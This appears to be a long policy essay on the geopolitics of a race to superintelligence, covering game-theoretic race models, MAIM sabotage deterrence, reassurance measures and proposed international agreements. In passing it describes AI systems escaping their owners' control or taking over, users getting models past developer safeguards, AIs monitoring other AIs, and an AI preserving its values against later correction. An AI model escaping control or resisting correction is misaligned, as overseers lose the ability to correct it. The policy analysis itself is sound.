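Whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how bad its participants think a catastrophe would be. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Slowing down for safety then makes a country less secure, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. The formula has no term for catastrophe, which the paper justifies by arguing that domination by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. That may describe how some governments think, but a government that did not expect to survive a catastrophe would have to take it into account.

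*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, does count it. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A side that builds it alone either wins or loses control of its AI. The game is a stag hunt when

chance of losing control > W / (W + D)

where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss in a catastrophe. If the two are equal, the chance must exceed 50 per cent. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent is the dividing line, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. One commenter objected that W could be very large for the people who decide, because a superintelligence might save them from dying of old age.

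The essay also points out that the formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to the rival. Fear of losing therefore cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can keep a race going, because each side needs more trust in the other before it holds back. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −9. If losing is worth −1, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. If losing is worth −5, the figure rises to 71 per cent.

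Countries also make these choices more than once. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive in any round with a fixed probability and let both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. The countries can then agree to be careful and threaten to rush in every later round if either breaks the agreement. The threat works if both countries do better under careful development than in a race, and if AGI seems far enough away for the earnings from ordinary AI to matter. It deters less as AGI approaches, because the countries have less future cooperation to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds something similar when rivals can inspect each other's research. Inspection slows the race for most of its length but makes the final stage less stable.

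### How rivalry erodes safety

There are more than two developers, and each can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams, n. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

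A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each settles on this level of safety:

s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

Cutting precautions slightly makes a team more likely to win, which matters more to the team when enmity is high. It also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those are half of all cases with two teams but only a tenth with ten, so each team has less to lose by being careless when there are more teams. When μ is large, skill decides the race, so cutting precautions does little to help a team win.

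Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 1, dropping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in capability, and their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
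| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

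Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to gamble. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, so a leader takes less care when its lead is narrow. Arms control inspections that show whether a rival is keeping its word build the trust that cooperation in a stag hunt depends on, but if they also reveal that the race is close, they could make both sides less careful.

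The model assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, that all teams dislike each other equally and that only the winner can cause a disaster. It also assumes that enmity never exceeds 1, meaning that no team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies that some people have felt more enmity than that. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the chance that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) recalls that he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

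### When would a state choose to pause?

The teams in that model can choose how careful to be, but none of them can call off the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a state would pause out of self-interest. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

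In this model, two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and if a pausing state wins, there is none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so when W is 1 the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be many times the value of winning. Raising C has the same effect as lowering enmity in the earlier model, because it makes who wins less important than whether the AI is safe.

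The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction is usually about 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. The model also uses the 15 per cent figure to determine how much speed a state gains by racing. Two equal states normally each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, but if one races while the other pauses, the one that races wins 82 per cent of the time.

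Each state has two thresholds. Above one level of C, it would rather pause if its rival pauses. Above another, it would pause even if its rival raced. Together, the two states' thresholds produce four possible "worlds":

- In **Preemption**, both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- In **Trust**, each will pause if the other does and race if the other does, as in a stag hunt.
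- In **Subversion**, the Frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the Laggard races because this is its only real chance.
- In **Safe Harmony**, catastrophe would be so costly that both pause.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas give the boundaries below. C is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win, and the winner takes everything in every row except the second.

| Situation | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
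|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| Equal states, winner's advantage of 0.7 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | none | above 5.9 |
| Equal states, twice the uncertainty | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | none | above 2.2 |
| Frontrunner has an 88% chance if both pause | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Suppose both states think that losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good. If neither is ahead, they can agree to pause as long as they trust each other. If one is well ahead, the leader will pause whatever the other does, but the follower will race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. If both think losing control would be even worse than that, a clear lead helps, because the follower no longer has to wonder whether the leader will pause.

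A smaller advantage for the winner moves states towards a pause, and so does greater uncertainty. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, uncertainty measures how much luck decides the race, and cutting corners helps less when luck matters more. They describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but their equations always produce a winner.

If racing carried a 30 per cent risk instead of 15, two equal states would enter the Trust world at a C of only 0.6, but neither would pause on its own until C reached about 21. The extra risk also brings extra speed, so a state that paused alone would be much more likely to lose.

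How states act depends on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this estimate is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, an international declaration by 28 countries later that year, and the new government institutes for AI safety. In one American poll, 64 per cent of people opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence shows growing concern, but it does not show that any government now fears a loss of control more than it wants to win. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that competition still dominates.

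In this model, a state that pauses still develops superintelligence, but slowly and safely, and one of the two states still wins in the end. If the winner takes everything, even Safe Harmony could end in a singleton, though its creators would have kept control of their AI.

### Does a race defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions made by supporters of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and above all concerned to survive. They conclude that a state would still have to get past three dangers to win the race.

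The most immediate danger of a race to superintelligence is war. If superintelligence would put every other state at the leader's mercy, a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The leader escapes this danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, if it can hide the project, or if the rivals think they might win. But if the rivals don't understand the stakes, they aren't racing. Hiding the project is hard because the data centres are enormous. And if the rivals think they can win, the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. If rivals can steal the leader's work, they will keep up with it, and if they can't, they are more likely to attack.

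The leader might also lose control of its AI. A system that can defeat every army could also destroy its owner if it stopped obeying. Such a system would probably have to improve very quickly to get so far ahead of the others, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Finally, even if a state won and kept control of the system, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to seize power at home and overthrow the political system.

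Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their printed table mistakenly swaps the last two payoffs. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do so, which is why they believe that even imperfect verification could be enough.

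Their argument is strongest against people who confidently hold both assumptions. A ruler who wanted to dominate the world, and not just survive, would value winning more than they assume. A state might also race for smaller gains, such as economic growth, without expecting a decisive advantage. If Kokotajlo is right that a gradual lead could become decisive, whoever is ahead might win without the extremely rapid improvement that makes control difficult.

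Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). They see three risks for a country that races: it might lose, it might provoke a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. Countries faced the first two risks in earlier arms races, but the third is new, and beating the rival would not remove it.

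On war, they add that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes. Two states could each believe they were ahead, or one could enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems. They also expect a race to discourage rivals from sharing safety research, although no state gains if its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

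Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They find neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they argue that claims of a race come mostly from Americans, including technology companies with an interest in making them. China's public behaviour is only weak evidence of its plans, since a secret project would look much the same from outside. But belief in a race could be self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, a country that wrongly believes its rival is racing will start to race, which gives the rival a good reason to do the same.

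### The case for racing

A country that holds back gains nothing if its rival doesn't. This is true even if the race is a stag hunt, because racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner, who calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He thinks governments that took the dangers seriously would also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind forever, and that any of them could break the treaty and start an intelligence explosion.

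The essay also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence offers no guide. A country can build nuclear weapons without ever firing them, and it can fire back if attacked. But building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, and a country that kept its promise not to build one would be unable to retaliate once another country had cheated and succeeded.

Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state concerned only with survival would race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, building carries a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20 per cent risk. Waiting would become the safer choice if an agreement brought the chance of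 a Chinese project below 10 per cent.

Waiting would also be the better choice if the United States feared China less. If a Chinese project has the same 10 per cent chance of losing control, and Chinese domination would be a tenth as bad as extinction, the expected loss from waiting is about 4 per cent of the loss from extinction, compared with 10 per cent from building. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how bad life under the rival would be.

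Supporters of an American lead argue that the winner's values might shape the world permanently, and that a government with elections and independent courts is more likely to let people live as they choose. Katzke and Futerman would also prefer American dominance to Chinese or Russian dominance if the United States kept its present character, but they doubt that it would.

A leader could also use its lead to be careful. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be far enough ahead to devote part of its lead to alignment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) offers some support from the history of the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists checked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Later programmes were less careful. The Soviet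 Union exploded a bomb over its own troops, and Indian workers dropped explosives while assembling their country's first device. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that the first project might attract the best people and have the most time to think.

Two models partly support the case for seeking a lead. In the full-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead makes the leader safer, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with a clear lead is the first to pause. But trying to get ahead doesn't produce a lead if the rival speeds up as well. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan would work only if China accepted defeat without starting a preventive war and the American government were willing to use its lead to improve safety. They see little sign of such willingness in the Trump administration. The current American lead of about seven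 months may also leave too little time to solve a hard alignment problem.

A country has the strongest case for racing when it is well ahead, would use its lead to work on safety, and cannot find out whether its rival has stopped. The case is weakest when the two countries are level, because both can become less careful without either gaining a lead.

### Four kinds of global solution

Even a leader that made its own AI safe would not have solved the whole problem, because somebody else could still build a dangerous one. Turchin and colleagues call alignment a local solution for this reason: it affects only one AI. A global solution ensures that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. They sort the global solutions into four groups, mainly by how many AI systems would eventually exist:

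1. **No AI:** a ban or some other obstacle prevents the creation or use of AGI.
2. **One AI:** the first superintelligent AI prevents the creation of any others.
3. **Net of AIs as AI police:** many AIs balance one another, evolve as a net and can stop any rogue AI from taking over the world.
4. **Humans inside AI:** people augment themselves with AI or become part of it.

The first group includes treaties, limits on scarce inputs such as chip factories, and attacks on the places where people develop AI. The second includes a takeover by one country's AI and AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than humans that would keep order while people worked out how to build a better one safely. Elon Musk is the best-known supporter of the third. The fourth includes models of human minds that work with an AI or control it from within.

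Anyone trying to prevent a singleton would want to avoid the second group, even if the AI is safe. Turchin and colleagues warned that it could also start a war, since other states might launch a nuclear attack to stop a project whose stated purpose was to shut down theirs. But they thought a ban would be hard to enforce without something similar. In their view, a United Nations agency able to find and stop every forbidden project would amount to a world government designed to contain AI, and they expected countries to accept one only after a spectacular accident.

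## Could rivals deter a bid for dominance?

No such agency exists, so a state that fears a rival's AI project has to rely on its own power to stop it. This can produce first-strike instability, in which fear of a rival's coming dominance makes attacking first look rational. Because governments act on what they believe, this fear could start a war even if the feared AI is impossible.

The more harm a war would do and the less likely an attack was to work, the surer a government would need to be that a rival would come to dominate before it attacked. Suppose it counts domination by a rival as a loss of 100 and a war as a loss of 40. If an attack were certain to stop the rival, the government would do better to attack once it thought domination more than 40 per cent likely. If the attack had only an even chance of working, domination would have to be more than 80 per cent likely. If the war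 also counted as a loss of more than 50, as a nuclear war surely would, attacking would not be worth it even if domination were otherwise certain.

Political scientists call such an attack preventive war. Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause one, according to Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which places work from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, at the low end. That work includes Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out the variables that shape the pressure to attack. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) says its findings suggest that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Explaining the stakes to a government could therefore also make it more willing to attack, which Clark sees as a trap for policy experts. RAND's *Riesgos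 geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger might add to the pressure to attack, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks to counter it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to turn this danger into a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that any state that bids aggressively for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age.

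Under MAD, a state that suffers a nuclear attack destroys its attacker in return, whereas MAIM has states act first and disable a rival's AI project before it gives its owner an advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They think a rival would have reason to act whether the project's owners kept or lost control of a superintelligence, and that the risk of losing control would worry even the owners' allies.

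Sabotage would begin with small, covert acts and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. To keep the escalation under control, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make the steps clear in advance, keep discussing what they would not tolerate, avoid fortifying their projects in threatening ways and eventually accept inspections.

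Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI powers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt say only that they expect it to become the default, while *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that it "may be". The claim that MAIM already describes the situation is hard to defend. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, asks why the United States and China have not already threatened or sabotaged each other's AI progress, beyond export controls. States may well have the means to practise MAIM without having adopted it.

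### Seeing the bid in time

A state can't deter a project it doesn't know about. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is easy to see coming, whereas a government might hide an AI project underground or spread it across many sites. A rival that found every data centre would still have to judge how dangerous the software inside was. MIRI adds that even developers can't predict how well their next model will do a given task, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after its main training.

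METR's experience supports the critics. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, its inspectors could not say precisely how much AI progress at the company had sped up. A foreign intelligence service might steal documents that METR never saw, but it would also have to allow for deception.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily, and that security at most laboratories is lax enough for a well-resourced state to learn what they are doing. They also argue that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a misreading has more serious consequences when states have a policy of sabotage. In the longer term, they propose inspections, which states could demand under threat of sabotage. MIRI finds this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out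 its threat. To avoid this, the state might have to threaten something other than a dangerous AI project, which would be closer to blackmail.

### Where is the line?

AI progress has no threshold as clear as a nuclear attack, so a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", when a huge number of AIs engineer the next generation of AI without human help. But AI research becomes automated gradually, as it has at Anthropic, and it is hard to say what share of automated research should alarm a rival.

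MIRI also considers this line too late, because a state would have to detect the recursion, decide what to do and stop it before the project produced a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence. The growth model's worked example, which lasts 17 months, is consistent with this. But after ten and a half months, progress in the example is only 2.3 times as fast, a change about as large as the one METR has already reported at Anthropic. A rival might therefore spend more than half of its warning time unsure whether anything unusual was happening.

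Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, and the United States could still retaliate afterwards. If a state learned of a rival's recursion only after the recursion had succeeded, it might have no way to respond, which weakens the comparison.

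MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the chip factories or the concentrations of compute that frontier AI requires. These are easier to monitor, and states would have more time to react. But states would also have to give up, or at least postpone, many of the benefits of advanced AI, which Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped to keep.

### Can sabotage stop a project?

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the consequences of succeeding would outweigh the gains. MAIM relies mainly on denial, and MIRI doubts that sabotage can deny enough. Developers who lose a training run can go back to an earlier version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games that MIRI describes,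 the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, only more slowly. These were only a few games, and their results depend on what the designers assumed about sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are much more fragile. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending against every threat would also take time and money away from research.

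A delay might be enough to prevent domination, because domination depends on the gap between the leader and its rivals. If China is seven months behind, an attack that delayed the United States by seven months would bring the two level. But the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese projects, and if both sides lost seven months, the gap would remain. Stealing the leader's model may be a better way to close it, as one commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested.

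Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push a determined state towards less alarming methods and make it spend heavily on defence, and that the state's refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case for making threats, but in making it they concede that threats might slow a bid for dominance without preventing it.

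### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. To attack, they would also have to break with current norms, under which training an AI is ordinary business but firing missiles at a data centre is an outrage.

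Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger, much as MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think that small early attacks would show resolve, and that MAIM would work even if nobody knew who was responsible, because the attack would still disable the project. But these last two arguments are in tension, because an anonymous attack can delay a project without showing the victim who objects or what would satisfy them.

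In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. He and his RAND colleagues had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

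Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race creates these dangers, and that without agreed steps for escalation and regular talks, states would strike in a less orderly way. They may be right that some fear of attack is unavoidable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Agreed steps would help if both sides moved through them slowly, but much less if a government believed it had only weeks before its rival became unstoppable.

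IAPS estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. It multiplies three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. But the second step already includes a six-month delay, so the estimates imply a 42 per cent chance of the delay and a 25 per cent chance that the delay occurs and the United States then backs down. They also leave out successful deterrence, in which the United States never races because it expects an attack.

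### Should AI projects stay vulnerable?

MAIM works only if states can sabotage each other's projects, so its supporters want those projects to stay vulnerable. IAPS suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and should keep computer security below the highest level. Weaker security would also help thieves who have no interest in stability. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that mutual vulnerability would be temporary and lead to agreements that states can verify. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* would also build on proposals for centralised international control.

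Mazarr instead wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and try not to fall far behind. The United States, at least, would also disperse and harden its data centres so that a first strike would fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to restricting the pace of AI. An attack that is unlikely to work is less tempting, as the calculation at the start of this section suggests.

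But hardening also removes the rivals' means of stopping a bid for dominance. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in a thousand uneven steps, none of which would give one country absolute power, so there would be no sudden bid to deter. If he is wrong, the leader could finish its project behind defences nobody could break, and its rivals might attack before those defences were ready.

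### Could the frontrunner reassure its rivals?

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make an attack on it seem unnecessary through what they call restraint. It would decide not to threaten the survival of other states, even if AI allowed it to, and would find ways to convince them of this. Its assurances would have to cover its companies too. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

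A rival has reason to start a preventive war only if it thinks that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival gives each of these a 70 per cent chance, assuming the previous ones are true, the chance of all three is 34 per cent. That would be too low to justify war in the earlier example, where an attack certain to succeed was worthwhile only above 40 per cent. Modest reassurance could therefore matter a great deal. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would achieve little, because Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises. Patell and Guest agree that promises alone are easy to make, and they look for commitments that would harm whoever broke them.

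A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its word is more useful than spending money to show goodwill, which would not work. Suppose that avoiding a war is worth 5 to any American government and that dominating the world is worth another 20 to an aggressive one. A peaceful government would spend up to 5 on a gesture that prevented the war, but an aggressive one would spend up to 25, so the gesture wouldn't show rivals which kind of government they face. If the penalty for breaking a promise is greater than 20, even an aggressive government does better to keep it, so rivals don't need to know which kind they face.

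Patell and Guest call this tying hands, but it is hard to find a penalty that would still hurt a country that had just become dominant. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, particularly if they gained from it. Other countries usually punish a country that cheats by refusing to deal with it later, which a dominant state might not mind. Rivals might also trust the current president but fear the next one, or fear what overwhelming power would do to anyone.

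The United States could offer something more concrete by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A dominant United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack the host at the same time as its main target.

Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, but Patell and Guest show that such a law could easily fail to cover a strike by AI systems. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An AI strike might not involve service members or last that long. Presidents can also keep some covert action secret from most of Congress.

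The most ambitious measures would limit what American AI systems and weapons can do. Developers' specifications for how a model should behave could require it to respect other countries' sovereignty. IAPS suggests that a model could refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block any successor without the same safeguard. If this worked, a government seeking world domination would have no AI that would help it. But users often get models to do things that developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's files can cheaply undo such training. An AI that protected its values in every later generation would also be very hard to correct if those values proved wrong.

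Weapons might be easier to limit. A missile that disables itself over certain countries needs only location data, but a weapon that fires only in self-defence has to determine who attacked first, and both sides would have an incentive to deceive it.

Rivals could check some of these measures much more easily than others:

| Measure | What outsiders could check | What they could not easily check |
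|---|---|---|
| Public pledges and laws on the use of force | The wording, and any open breach | Covert action, and what a later government would do |
| Chips held abroad | How many chips the host holds | How much compute remains elsewhere |
| Sovereignty written into model specifications | The published text | Whether every copy of the model obeys it |
| Weapons with built-in limits | Weapons that inspectors may examine | Tampering, and replacements without the limits |
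| AI systems unable to help with domination | Very little with present methods | Hidden systems, and later uses of their inventions |

The measures that outsiders can check most easily would do the least to prevent a singleton. A state able to rule the world would still be a singleton even if it had promised not to use that power. Only limiting its abilities would change that, and rivals would want proof that no system without those limits existed anywhere else. Patell and Guest think such proof might require tracking large amounts of compute throughout the United States. American leaders would be very unlikely to accept that scrutiny unless China did too.

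## Could states agree to slow down together?

China and the United States might each accept close scrutiny as part of a deal that slowed them both. A stag hunt requires trust that the two governments lack, but verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, could replace some of it. Two groups have worked out such a deal in detail. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs, published Plan A, a scenario in which progress continues under joint controls and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

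### MIRI's draft: a halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that nearly every other state would join. They argue that a partial halt would gain little time. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

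The agreement limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

- Below 10^22 operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they need approval, and the coalition monitors the run.
- Above 10^24, the agreement prohibits training.

The agreement's upper limit would have prohibited training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. People could still use models that already exist.

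A forbidden project could reach the upper limit in about a month with a thousand H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers often use as a unit of compute. This is a rough estimate, based on each chip being able to perform about 10^15 operations per second, of which it might manage 40 per cent in practice. Inspectors would therefore have to look for sites much smaller than the data centres that train today's best models.

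Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and limits that are too high could be disastrous. Better software also makes any fixed limit weaker over time. Chan and colleagues' growth model includes an estimate that software improvements halve the compute needed for a given ability every 4.5 months. If that rate continues, a training run of 10^24 operations two years from now will achieve what takes about 4 × 10^25 today. The coalition could lower its limits, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

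For this reason the agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, which might include work on training large models on ordinary computers. The coalition would enforce these rules partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The research rules are probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a researcher can work out a new algorithm on paper and test it on a few chips, whereas a data centre needs a large supply of electricity.

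An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Countries that refused to take part would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, the coalition would disrupt their AI projects. The agreement therefore keeps some of MAIM's deterrence, but with the earlier and clearer line that MIRI prefers.

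### Plan A: a slower climb

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a forecast. Its authors expect superintelligence in about 2030 if no one intervenes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the scenario has the American government make only good decisions, while every other government follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also wrote some of the scenario.

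In the late 2020s, an American president proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts because it shares some of the American worries about AI, and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The two countries then take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit.

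AI companies in both countries continue to train and sell models, but only up to a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. The scenario doesn't assume that these AIs are fully aligned. It relies on keeping them in secure data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report suspicious behaviour to humans. Millions or even billions of these AIs then work on alignment.

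In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview from 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo gives four principles behind the plan. Countries should prohibit rapid intelligence explosions, publish nearly everything about how developers train frontier models, let other companies and countries catch up, and make progress reversible in case the deal fails. Customers' conversations with AI would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check that it did, so there would be no global regulator.

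Publishing research is the plan's most direct protection against a singleton. Kokotajlo's earlier argument about a gradual takeoff depended on one project hoarding its discoveries, and a project that has to publish them can't build a lead that way. Several companies in several countries would have similar models before any model became capable enough to take over.

Economic growth could still break the balance. In Alexander's example, if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The countries therefore limit their growth too, and confine the fastest-growing industries to special zones that all parties monitor.

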